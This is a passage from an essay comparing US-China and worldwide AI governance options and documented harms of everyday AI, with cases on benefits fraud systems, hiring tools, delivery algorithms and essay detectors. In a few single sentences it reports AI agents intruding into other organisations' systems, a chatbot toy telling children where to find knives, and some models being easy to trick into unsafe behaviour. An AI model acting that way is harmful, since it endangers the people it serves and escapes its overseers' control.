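Xiao warns that sanctions, export controls and the responses to them could become a cycle of escalation that undermines the AI dialogue. So far the leaders have kept talking. They agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel while the chip controls were in force, and they met in Shenzhen on the day the November rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI.

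The damage is more likely to show among the people who would do the technical work. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that they need to be able to compare methods without fearing that a meeting will make later travel harder or cause trouble for their employers. Even if the two presidents agree on an incident channel, it will work badly if the engineers on either end have never spoken. The new rule may also have derailed the separate AI session promised for November, though there is no direct evidence of this.

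Relaxing the controls has not obviously built trust either. Washington opened the way for H200 sales in January, but Chinese companies ordered few. The conditions may have put buyers off, since they had to reveal their remote customers and could have lost their supply if policy changed again. Whatever the cause, the low orders give American negotiators reason to think that offering chips would gain them little in a safety deal.

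Xiao's modest request that governments avoid new restrictions just before a session should now be easier to grant. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. Bessent's Treasury also leads the AI talks, so one department can weigh a new restriction against its effect on the next meeting.

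It went ahead anyway in November, and domestic politics may explain the timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stepped down a few days before. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), reports had linked one of his business associates to $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and some of those chips may have gone to China. If the administration expected hard questions from Congress, it had little reason to wait until after Shenzhen.

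### Recommender systems, robots and chatbots

People who want to compete without limits care about frontier AI because it affects military and economic power. The November rule deliberately exempts commercial recommender systems, a very common kind of everyday AI, because the bureau says they do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer can still rent American chips abroad to decide which shoes to show a customer. According to a footnote, the rule uses "SI" instead of "AI" because of an executive order. American regulations therefore count even everyday recommender systems as super intelligence, which supports the broad reading of the September summit text.

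Everyday products do become part of the dispute when one government suspects that the other could gain access to them. The Trump administration has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and of power inverters, devices that connect solar panels to the grid and can often be controlled over the internet. Xiao writes that American officials have also considered extra security reviews for Chinese models. Washington debated a ban during the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey of open models.

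China has acted similarly. Its national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the technology company Alibaba then barred its staff from using the model. Harding adds that China has banned sales of products from the American memory-chip maker Micron and blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company formerly based in China.

Some of these fears may be justified, since a foreign company that can update millions of inverters could in principle switch them off. But a security review covers who controls a product, not whether it treats people fairly. Suppose the retail chain that ranks job applicants runs its tool on Kimi and Washington bans Chinese models after all. The chain could switch to Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, which Raschka puts 177 days behind the frontier. Ergo is slightly weaker than Kimi, and the tool could still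 mark down the woman returning from parental leave.

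## The case for one worldwide framework covering all AI

Supporters of a worldwide framework begin their argument with people like the rejected job applicant. They want every state to help write the rules, and the rules to cover AI in shops, schools and clinics as well as the most powerful systems.

Their best argument is that shared rules would give more influence over suppliers to countries that buy their AI from abroad, which is most of the world. Harm from everyday AI usually stays inside one country, but the supplier often sells the same product in many. Suppose the retail chain opens branches in a small country, and labour inspectors there discover the fault in its tool. They can fine the chain or ban the tool, but the foreign company that built it may not think one small market is worth the cost of a redesign. If sixty countries required the same test, the company would have a good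 reason to run it before selling the tool anywhere.

The UN Secretary-General made the political case in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on Artificial Intelligence*, he said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern a technology that would shape everyone's future. He pointed out that a third of humanity is still offline and that computing power, data and expertise remain concentrated. He wanted common approaches to testing, and said nobody should give a child an AI system until it has been proven safe.

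A worldwide framework could also offer a bargain that a two-country deal can't. In the UN consultations of 2026, governments as a group put building their own AI capacity first. They may be more willing to accept duties to test AI and report its failures if they also get training, computing power and models they can adapt. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

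### China's official version

The Chinese government has argued for such a framework since October 2023, when Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In this short declaration, China supports an equal right for all countries to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. States that supply AI abroad should "respect other countries' national sovereignty" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). Under another clause, developers should avoid bias over ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. The woman returning from parental leave could reasonably rely on that clause, but the initiative created no body to hear her complaint.

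Jamestown's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) traces how Beijing developed the idea at its annual AI conference in Shanghai. In 2024 the conference issued a declaration that covered public participation and quality of life as well as safety. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a new international organisation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the plan as a road map for developing AI as well as governing it.

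Xi gave the fullest statement of the Chinese position on 17 July 2026, in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He wanted governments to align their strategies, rules and technical standards and to agree soon on a global framework, with an important role for the United Nations. He also called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. He encouraged open-source AI, said AI should not erode the cultures of different countries, and opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a fairly clear reference to American export controls.

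Fairness in this speech mostly means fairness between countries. When Xi warned of "new historical injustice in AI", he was talking about developing countries falling further behind. He did not mention workers rejected by a program or families who lose their benefits because of one.

The conference chair's statement comes much closer to everyday AI. BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026) reproduces its fifteen points. They include a request that governments assess AI's effect on employment and protect workers' rights and dignity, as well as calls for stronger protection of personal information and clear limits on what AI agents may decide. The statement also suggests international trade rules for AI and mutual recognition of standards, so that a product tested in one country need not be retested in another.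 But a chair's statement is only the host's summary of a meeting, and governments do not sign it.

Xi's practical offers were modest. Over five years, China will provide developing countries with a total of 5,000 places in training courses and seminars. It will also set up centres for applying AI with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union, and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system.

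Cheap open-weight models may matter more to these countries than the training, but Beijing's policy on them is uncertain. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models. If Beijing restricts downloads, its policy will be much like the American controls it criticises.

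### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is not part of the UN, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

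The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August the total was 38. The United States and India have not joined. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) attributes India's absence to possible security concerns and geopolitical alignments.

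In November the standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China was taking the lead in ratifying it (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*). That wording suggests that most of the other signatories had not yet ratified it.

The voting rules are more equal than critics might expect. Sytnik (2026), writing in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes the text of the agreement published in Russia. Each member has one vote in the council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 signatories take their seats, 26 votes will be enough, so China could in principle be outvoted. By contrast, the draft superintelligence treaty would give both China and the United States a veto. But Sytnik also points out that although most states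 now discuss the rules, a minority controls the models, computing power, data and standards. A country that depends on Chinese models and training may hesitate to vote against China.

WAICO may deal only with civilian uses of AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source AI. None of these would let it inspect a company, order a product off the market or compensate someone an AI system had treated unfairly, so a member's own authorities would have to act in those cases.

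In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) predicted before the organization's founding that it would have mostly developing countries as members, set no political test for entry, and overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI, which defines itself by human rights and democratic values. The founding members largely fit this prediction. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both bodies, but most of the others belong only to WAICO.

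### An alternative to the UN, or a way into it

WAICO's critics disagree about what it is for. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, thinks it will help make state control of information look normal. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), he argues that WAICO can gain influence without replacing existing bodies, by training officials, setting standards and building networks. Its members can then promote China's approach in more important forums.

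Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Slovak think tank, doubts that norms are WAICO's main purpose. On present evidence, she sees it mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects Chinese principles to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. Her account explains WAICO's appeal to members better than Caster's does, since a government that wants cheap AI benefits even if members never agree on a rule. She also sees a possible safety benefit, because WAICO could encourage more rigorous testing. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

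Chatham House reads Xi's phrase "human control" as control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. That is how AI regulation works inside China. But Xi's speech also refers to preventing loss of control, a concern many Western scientists share, so he may well mean both.

The organisation has already become part of the rivalry it was supposed to stay out of. In August the State Department was preparing a letter telling partner countries to choose a side, according to Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) says the letter was meant for 35 countries and warned that joining rival initiatives might be incompatible with Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chips, minerals and other AI supplies. Kazakhstan had joined both the organisation and Pax Silica. China replied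 that forcing countries to choose would serve nobody's interests.

Vaknin (2026), in *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order*, advises Israel not to join WAICO because membership could cause friction with Washington. The same reasoning would deter other close American partners, and a framework they cannot join without a penalty is not worldwide. The texts that the United States and China have already supported are a better place to look for a framework both could accept.

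### UN, UNESCO and G20 texts

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. Member states agreed that people have the same rights online as offline, including throughout the life of an AI system. They also called on one another to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The Chinese resolution also calls for an open, fair and non-discriminatory business environment, wording that Beijing can quote against export controls.

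Both resolutions passed without a vote. They cover all civilian AI, including hiring tools and school chatbots, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations.

The UN then created two small institutions. A panel of 40 scientists publishes evidence about AI but does not tell governments what to do, and the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets all member states discuss that evidence and compare policies. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. China supports both institutions, but the United States does not. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, who were approved by 117 votes to 2.

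UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* is the most detailed of the universal texts. It covers AI from research to disposal, with chapters on education, health and work, and it rejects the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. All 193 member states accepted it, including China, which still uses AI for surveillance on a very large scale. The United States was outside UNESCO at the time. It rejoined in 2023, but its latest withdrawal takes effect at the end of December 2026.

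The G20 principles of 2019 are shorter, and Trump's first administration and the Chinese government endorsed them together. They borrow from principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, had just adopted. Under one G20 principle that is unusually helpful to the job applicant, someone harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the result using plain information about the factors behind it. But the principles create no legal duty and no place to take the challenge.

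### A binding convention and a series of summits

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention covers AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States that ratify it must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them, so it would cover an algorithm that flags benefit fraud. For other companies, each state may apply the convention's duties directly or take different measures of its own. The convention exempts national security and, in most cases, research.

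The Biden administration signed the convention in September 2024, but the United States has not ratified it. China is not a party, and could join only if the existing parties unanimously agreed to invite it. Guey and colleagues call this kind of entry "values-gated". WAICO, by contrast, has open membership. The entry rule makes the convention a poor basis for a US-China agreement, even though it is the only text discussed here that sets binding duties on how governments use AI.

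The AI summits have varied more in attendance and results. At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that was mainly about frontier AI but also acknowledged that AI was already in use in housing, employment and education. In Seoul in May 2024, the United States signed and China did not. At Paris in February 2025, where the hosts shifted the focus towards jobs, access and sustainability, China signed and the United States refused. Both countries endorsed the declaration from New Delhi in February 2026. None of these texts is binding, and each new host can change the subject.

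### Technical standards

ISO and IEC, two international bodies that publish voluntary technical standards, work more slowly, but both countries take part. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation, represents the United States, and a government agency represents China. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard the two bodies published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses. To comply, the organisation must assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibility, monitor its systems and correct problems. An outside auditor can then certify it.

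Both the retail chain and the developer of its model could apply for this certificate. But the standard covers how an organisation manages AI and sets no limit on error rates or bias. The chain might document its ranking tool thoroughly, judge the remaining risk acceptable and pass the audit, and the applicant would still not have an interview. A more specific standard for testing hiring tools would help her more.

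| Instrument | AI covered | Legal force | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on trustworthy AI (March 2024) | All civilian AI | Non-binding | Proposed it | Co-sponsored it |
| UN resolution on capacity-building (July 2024) | All civilian AI, mainly access and training | Non-binding | Co-sponsored it | Proposed it |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | All civilian AI | None; evidence and discussion | Voted against the panel's appointment | Supports both |
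| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | All AI | Non-binding | Leaves UNESCO at the end of 2026 | Accepted it |
| G20 AI principles (2019) | All AI | Non-binding | Endorsed them | Endorsed them |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Government AI; private AI by a method each party chooses | Binding on states that ratify | Signed, not ratified | Not a party |
| AI summit declarations (2023–2026) | Frontier AI at first, later AI in general | Non-binding | Signed all but Paris | Signed all but Seoul |
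| WAICO agreement (2026) | All civilian AI | Treaty founding an organisation; no rules for AI products yet | Outside | Host; ratified |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | AI in any organisation that builds or uses it | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Takes part through ANSI | Takes part |

The table shows that "all AI" nearly always means all civilian AI. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, describes separate UN discussions among states on autonomous weapons and on the wider military use of AI.

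### From voluntary standard to trade rule

A voluntary standard can gain legal force through the World Trade Organization, to which both countries belong. Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade aims to stop governments from using product rules as disguised trade protection. Article 2.4 requires governments to use the relevant international standard, if one exists, as a basis for mandatory product rules, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, a rule that follows the standard and pursues a recognised aim, such as safety, is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

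If ISO and IEC agreed on a safety test for toys that answer children's questions with a chatbot, a government could still decide not to regulate the toys. But if it made a test compulsory, it would have to base it on the international one or be ready to explain why not. A factory in Shenzhen could then design its toys to pass much the same test in many markets. This arrangement would be close to what Guterres asked for, and no government would have to sign a treaty on AI.

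A case about sardines shows that the duty can matter. The EU allowed only one European species to be sold as sardines, while an international food standard allowed others if the label identified the species. Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have based its rule on the standard. The standard had been voluntary until a government regulated the same product.

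WAICO might eventually use this route. In a later dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body held that an international standardising body must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members and have recognised activities in standardisation. WAICO's open membership could help it meet the first condition. It does not yet meet the second because it has published no standards, and other governments would probably dispute any claim that it does.

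However, this route does not reach most everyday AI. The agreement applies to goods, and employers usually use hiring tools as online services. The WTO's separate agreement on services has a much weaker reference to international standards. The goods agreement also excludes the specifications governments set when they buy products for their own use, which leaves out much of the AI in benefits offices and state schools. A management standard like 42001 also fits poorly because it describes an organisation, not a product.

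Governments can also invoke national security, and the United States would probably do so for many Chinese systems. If a dispute went to a panel, the losing government could leave it unresolved indefinitely by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because Washington blocked the appointment of new judges.

### Three American objections

American officials object to worldwide rules partly because they expect authoritarian governments to use them against speech. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". The Chinese proposals give him some reason for concern. The 2023 initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's social order. A government could use that language to demand that a foreign chatbot refuse to discuss its leaders'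 record. The paper on "digital sovereignty" that Beijing presented at the UN in July 2026 would let each state choose its own path for the technology. Caster thinks that in practice this means deferring to state control of information.

Supporters of worldwide rules can reply that the American resolution of 2024, which China co-sponsored, protects rights online, but the resolution can't be enforced. They could more convincingly propose leaving political content out of the rules. Governments don't need to agree on what citizens may say in order to test whether a toy encourages a child to hurt herself or whether a hiring tool marks down mothers. The objection is a good reason to reject global rules on AI's "values", but a weak reason to reject a shared test of whether a product works.

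The next objection is that China would capture the institution. China hosts WAICO, supplies much of the technology its members want and probably has more staff to send to meetings than most of them. In Paris, Vance warned that partnership with governments like China's could chain a country to an "authoritarian master". Some Chinese commentators make a similar argument about the United States. The columnist Chen Xia, quoted in Asia Times (2026), thinks the United States is using its AI talks with China to promote global rules that would leave other countries at a permanent disadvantage.

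Staying away from UNESCO and the UN dialogue does not solve this problem, because American absence gives China more influence over the text, which will still shape what other countries buy. The case for staying out of WAICO is stronger, because American membership would give Beijing's organisation a legitimacy it now lacks, while the United States would gain only one vote among many. A government can sensibly refuse to join WAICO and still send its best people to ISO.

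The last objection is that a worldwide framework would move too slowly, and the record supports the critics. UN members called for a global dialogue in September 2024, the month OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. The first session took place 22 months later, when reasoning models were already ordinary products. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, a position Trump repeated in Shenzhen.

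Slow negotiations do less damage to rules about everyday AI than to limits on frontier models. A compute threshold can be out of date within months, but the right to learn why a program rejected you, and to ask a person to look again, applies equally well to a scoring program from 2015 and an AI agent from 2026. A worldwide process that takes five years could still produce useful rules on such rights, though it would be much too slow to respond to a new hacking ability.

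### Is vagueness the price of breadth?

Guey and colleagues think a body open to every state accepts "normative thinness" in return for its breadth. To support this, they compared fifteen AI instruments, scoring each principle 0, 0.5 or 1 according to the emphasis the instrument's founding text gave it. They then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety, for a possible range of −2 to +3. The EU's AI Act scored −2, the Council of Europe convention −1.5, the UN dialogue and panel 0, UNESCO's recommendation +1 and WAICO +2.

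The scores depend on the researchers' judgement, and the scale counts three principles on one side and two on the other, so small differences mean little. They also measure what a text emphasises, not how precise it is. A separate, more relevant score gives one point each for a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership, though a body can have all five and still produce vague rules. The four bodies that screen members for shared values average 3.5 out of 5, and the four that are open to all average 2. WAICO had one point when the paper appeared in June. It has since gained a published agreement, voting rules and a list of members, which should bring it to at least 3.

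People can also agree on words while disagreeing about what they mean. Guey and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that the guidelines seemed to agree on a few principles but differed widely on how to interpret and apply them. Similarly, nearly every government accepted UNESCO's rejection of mass surveillance without having to agree on which camera networks it would forbid.

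A treaty with wide membership can still set precise rules. Every UN member has ratified the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which sets precise dates for phasing out particular chemicals. Negotiators could be precise partly because the list of substances was short. A framework for all states and all AI, however, would have to cover cancer scans, song recommendations and police cameras in one text, and the only wording that fits all three is likely to be very general.

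Supporters would therefore do better to seek separate standards for different uses of AI and keep participation open to all countries. One standard could cover how to test hiring tools for bias, and another how to test toys that talk to children. American and Chinese engineers could help write both through ISO, without the United States accepting UN authority over AI or China accepting a Western test of political values. Each government would still have to make the tests compulsory at home.

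## The case for putting AI already in use first

Governments can require tests for hiring tools or talking toys now, without waiting for ISO to agree on one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give perhaps the fullest argument for starting with systems like these in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades while people kept control of them. If AI follows the same pattern, most of the harm will come from people and organisations using it to advance their own interests. They list discrimination, mass surveillance and heavy job losses in some occupations among these harms.

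Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to a person or what the person will do, such as commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, so a limit on training compute would miss them. More complex tools can fail too. The software company Epic sold hospitals a program for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The program partly relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors tend to do once they suspect an infection.

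### Benefits in Michigan, health codes in Henan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud by comparing claimants' reports with their employers' records. It could spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over every week, so someone who lost a job in February might appear to have drawn both pay and benefits in March. MiDAS then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud. The agency demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collected both from wages and tax refunds.

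By August 2015, when the agency stopped the automatic findings, MiDAS had made 40,195 of them with no human involvement. The state later judged 85% of these wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were also wrong, so human involvement reduced the error rate but left it high. The agency refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages, and the state settled for a further $20 million. By then nine years had passed, and some claimants had gone bankrupt.

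In Henan, the software worked as officials directed. During the pandemic, a phone app gave each resident a green, yellow or red code based on travel, contacts and test results. A red code barred people from trains and public buildings and could send them into quarantine. In April 2022, several rural banks in the province froze withdrawals. When depositors set out in June for Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their savings, officials turned their codes red.

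The city's disciplinary investigators found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 871 of whom were not in Zhengzhou. They dismissed one official, demoted another and gave three more lighter penalties. The depositors needed a rule against using health data to stop protests, rather than a more accurate algorithm, and they needed an authority willing to enforce that rule before the case became a national scandal.

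### Job applicants and delivery riders

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, arguing that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

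In 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. That theory would let applicants, such as the woman returning from parental leave in the earlier example, sue the company that supplied a tool as well as the company that used it. In May 2025, more than two years after Mobley sued, the judge let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim but did not decide whether the tools discriminate. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue, though nobody knows how many of those decisions its AI influenced.

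Chinese food-delivery platforms use algorithms to set each rider's route and deadline. In 2020 a former station manager for Meituan, the largest platform, told the magazine Renwu that the limit for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders kept up by running red lights and riding against traffic. The system then used their faster times to shorten the deadlines again.

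About 3 million people delivered for Meituan in the first half of 2020. Renwu cited Shanghai police figures showing that an accident killed or injured a delivery rider every two and a half days in the first half of 2017. The figures do not show how many of those accidents the deadlines caused. After the article appeared, Meituan gave riders eight minutes' leeway, and its rival Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait longer, which made riders' safety depend on customers' willingness to wait. Regulators then told platforms to stop judging riders by the strictest possible times, and Meituan later promised to phase out fines for lateness.

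### Essays and headbands

Many schools and universities use software to decide whether a student or a chatbot wrote an essay. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven of these detectors on 91 human-written essays from a Chinese education forum. The essays were written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average the detectors classified 61% of them as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

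The detectors measured how predictable each word was, and people writing in a second language tend to choose more predictable words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average rate of false accusations fell to about 12%. Using a chatbot could therefore make a student's writing less likely to be flagged. Nobody has a good count of the students wrongly accused. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector, which was not in the Stanford test. The university calculated that even at the 1% error rate Turnitin claimed, the tool could have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers Vanderbilt students submitted in 2022.

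In 2019 a primary school in Jinhua, in eastern China, had pupils wear headbands that were supposed to measure concentration from brain signals. A light on the forehead showed the teacher which pupils were losing focus, and parents received the scores. BrainCo, a company founded in Massachusetts, made the headbands, but the local education bureau was able to stop the trial on its own after a public outcry.

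### How widely governments, firms and schools use AI

American federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than a year earlier, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Some of the increase probably reflects better reporting. The agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning the system's output is the main basis for an important decision or action. Agencies are supposed to report how they test and monitor such systems and handle appeals, but some of this information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact systems already running. This does not prove that the safeguards were missing too, but someone wrongly refused a benefit would find it hard to know whether they existed.

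State and local governments are not in that count, though they run much of the benefits system. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* warns that software used to determine eligibility for benefits can worsen decisions while leaving individual workers more responsible for them. ITIF's *Over 70 Percent of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) reports on a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including the United States but not China. Over 70% used AI, but only 18% thought their government used it effectively.

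The Center for Democracy and Technology found that about 85% of American schoolteachers and a similar share of students had used AI in the 2024–25 school year. Fewer businesses had adopted it, and between one in six and one in five American firms said they used it in Census Bureau surveys at the end of 2025. The best official figure for China covers people rather than institutions. The state's internet information centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population.

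### Do warnings about superintelligence serve the companies?

Some researchers think governments neglect AI already in use partly because AI companies have persuaded them to focus on AGI instead. *AI's False Gods* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments". It argues that constantly promising a machine that will soon solve any problem gives officials an excuse to wait and investors a reason to pay for data centres. The promise also makes nurses and teachers who know how a tool fails on the job seem less expert than the engineers who built it. Warnings of extinction can have the same effect, the report says, because they also portray AI as all-powerful and encourage Washington to treat it as an arms race with China.

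*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that warnings about AI killing everyone can help sell it. In an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argues that companies should answer for harm under existing laws. She calls the companies' stance "a ploy for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour.

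In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the danger in 2013, before the company existed. Others have given up shares worth millions to leave AI companies and warn about them.

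This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere. It doesn't answer the AI Now Institute's point about the warnings' effect, since a sincere warning can still attract investors or justify delay. But a warning can also be true even if it helps the company that gives it. It is better to judge a proposed rule by what it does than by the motives of its supporters. A licence that only the richest laboratories could afford would protect them from competitors, while a rule that made them pay for damage would not.

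The AI Now Institute's scepticism about the technology has held up less well. In June 2025 it wrote of the "shallowness of today’s AI models". A year later OpenAI's agents were breaking into other organisations' systems. By November 2026 the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was separating real safety concerns from what she considers unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and recommending the methods engineers already use to assess risk (AI Now Institute, 2026). Those methods could apply to both frontier models and fraud detectors.

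### Which everyday harms cross borders

These cases don't show that Washington needs Beijing's help, because in each one a government already had power over the system and acted late. Michigan could have tested MiDAS before switching it on, and Zhengzhou could have kept its health data away from the officials handling the protest. Meituan's deadlines endangered riders working in China under Chinese labour law.

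Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to expect this pattern. When a country regulates the use of AI badly, its own people suffer most of the resulting accidents, so it gains little by being careless. They compare everyday AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons, but there was no comparable race to build power stations, and fear of local accidents held the industry back in many places. They concede that a government might accept accidents at home to help its AI industry win abroad, but in 2025 they saw no sign of this. Some rules on use, such as letting a benefit claimant appeal to a person, would not slow the laboratories developing AI.

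Fraud is the clearest exception. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues, then transferred about $25 million. Scam compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia have robbed both Chinese and American victims. Neither country's police can easily reach the criminals or the money alone, so quick requests to freeze accounts and shared information about new methods would help both. This work belongs mostly with police and banks because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out about phishing, a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or theft.

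Synthetic media crosses borders just as easily. Someone in one country can take a schoolgirl's photograph, make a sexual image of her with a model from another and post it on a site in a third. The United States and China could agree on a technical format for labelling AI-generated images, so that a label added in Shenzhen remained readable in Chicago, and on a contact for urgent removal requests. People could still strip the labels out. Political fakes would be even harder to control, because a government may be behind them. Microsoft reported that a group linked to China had used faked audio during Taiwan's election in January 2024.

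A fault in an exported product can reach many homes at once. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG tested Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and came from a company based in Singapore. In long conversations, the bear told testers where to find knives and discussed sexual topics. OpenAI cut off the toymaker's access, and the company temporarily withdrew the bear. The United States can ban a dangerous toy at its own border, but it would learn of the danger sooner if Chinese inspectors shared what they found at the factory. As the Kumma case also shows, the developer of a frontier model can sometimes stop an everyday harm faster than a regulator can.

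Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, are also exported, but as apps they don't pass through customs. Talkie, from the Shanghai company MiniMax, gained a large American audience. American families have sued Character.AI, a US company, over the deaths of teenagers who had used its chatbots. Each government can set age limits for apps sold in its own market, but it may struggle to get conversation records or safety tests from a developer in the other country. An agreement could provide for access to them.

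### The reply from people who put frontier risk first

People who put frontier risk first can accept everything in the Michigan and Henan cases. They can reply that Michigan could repay the people MiDAS accused, however late, but nobody could compensate anyone after people lost control of a system more capable than its makers. They can also argue that the two governments should save their limited negotiating time for dangers that neither can contain alone. This is a strong argument about diplomatic priorities, but it gives a state legislature no reason to delay a law on hiring tools.

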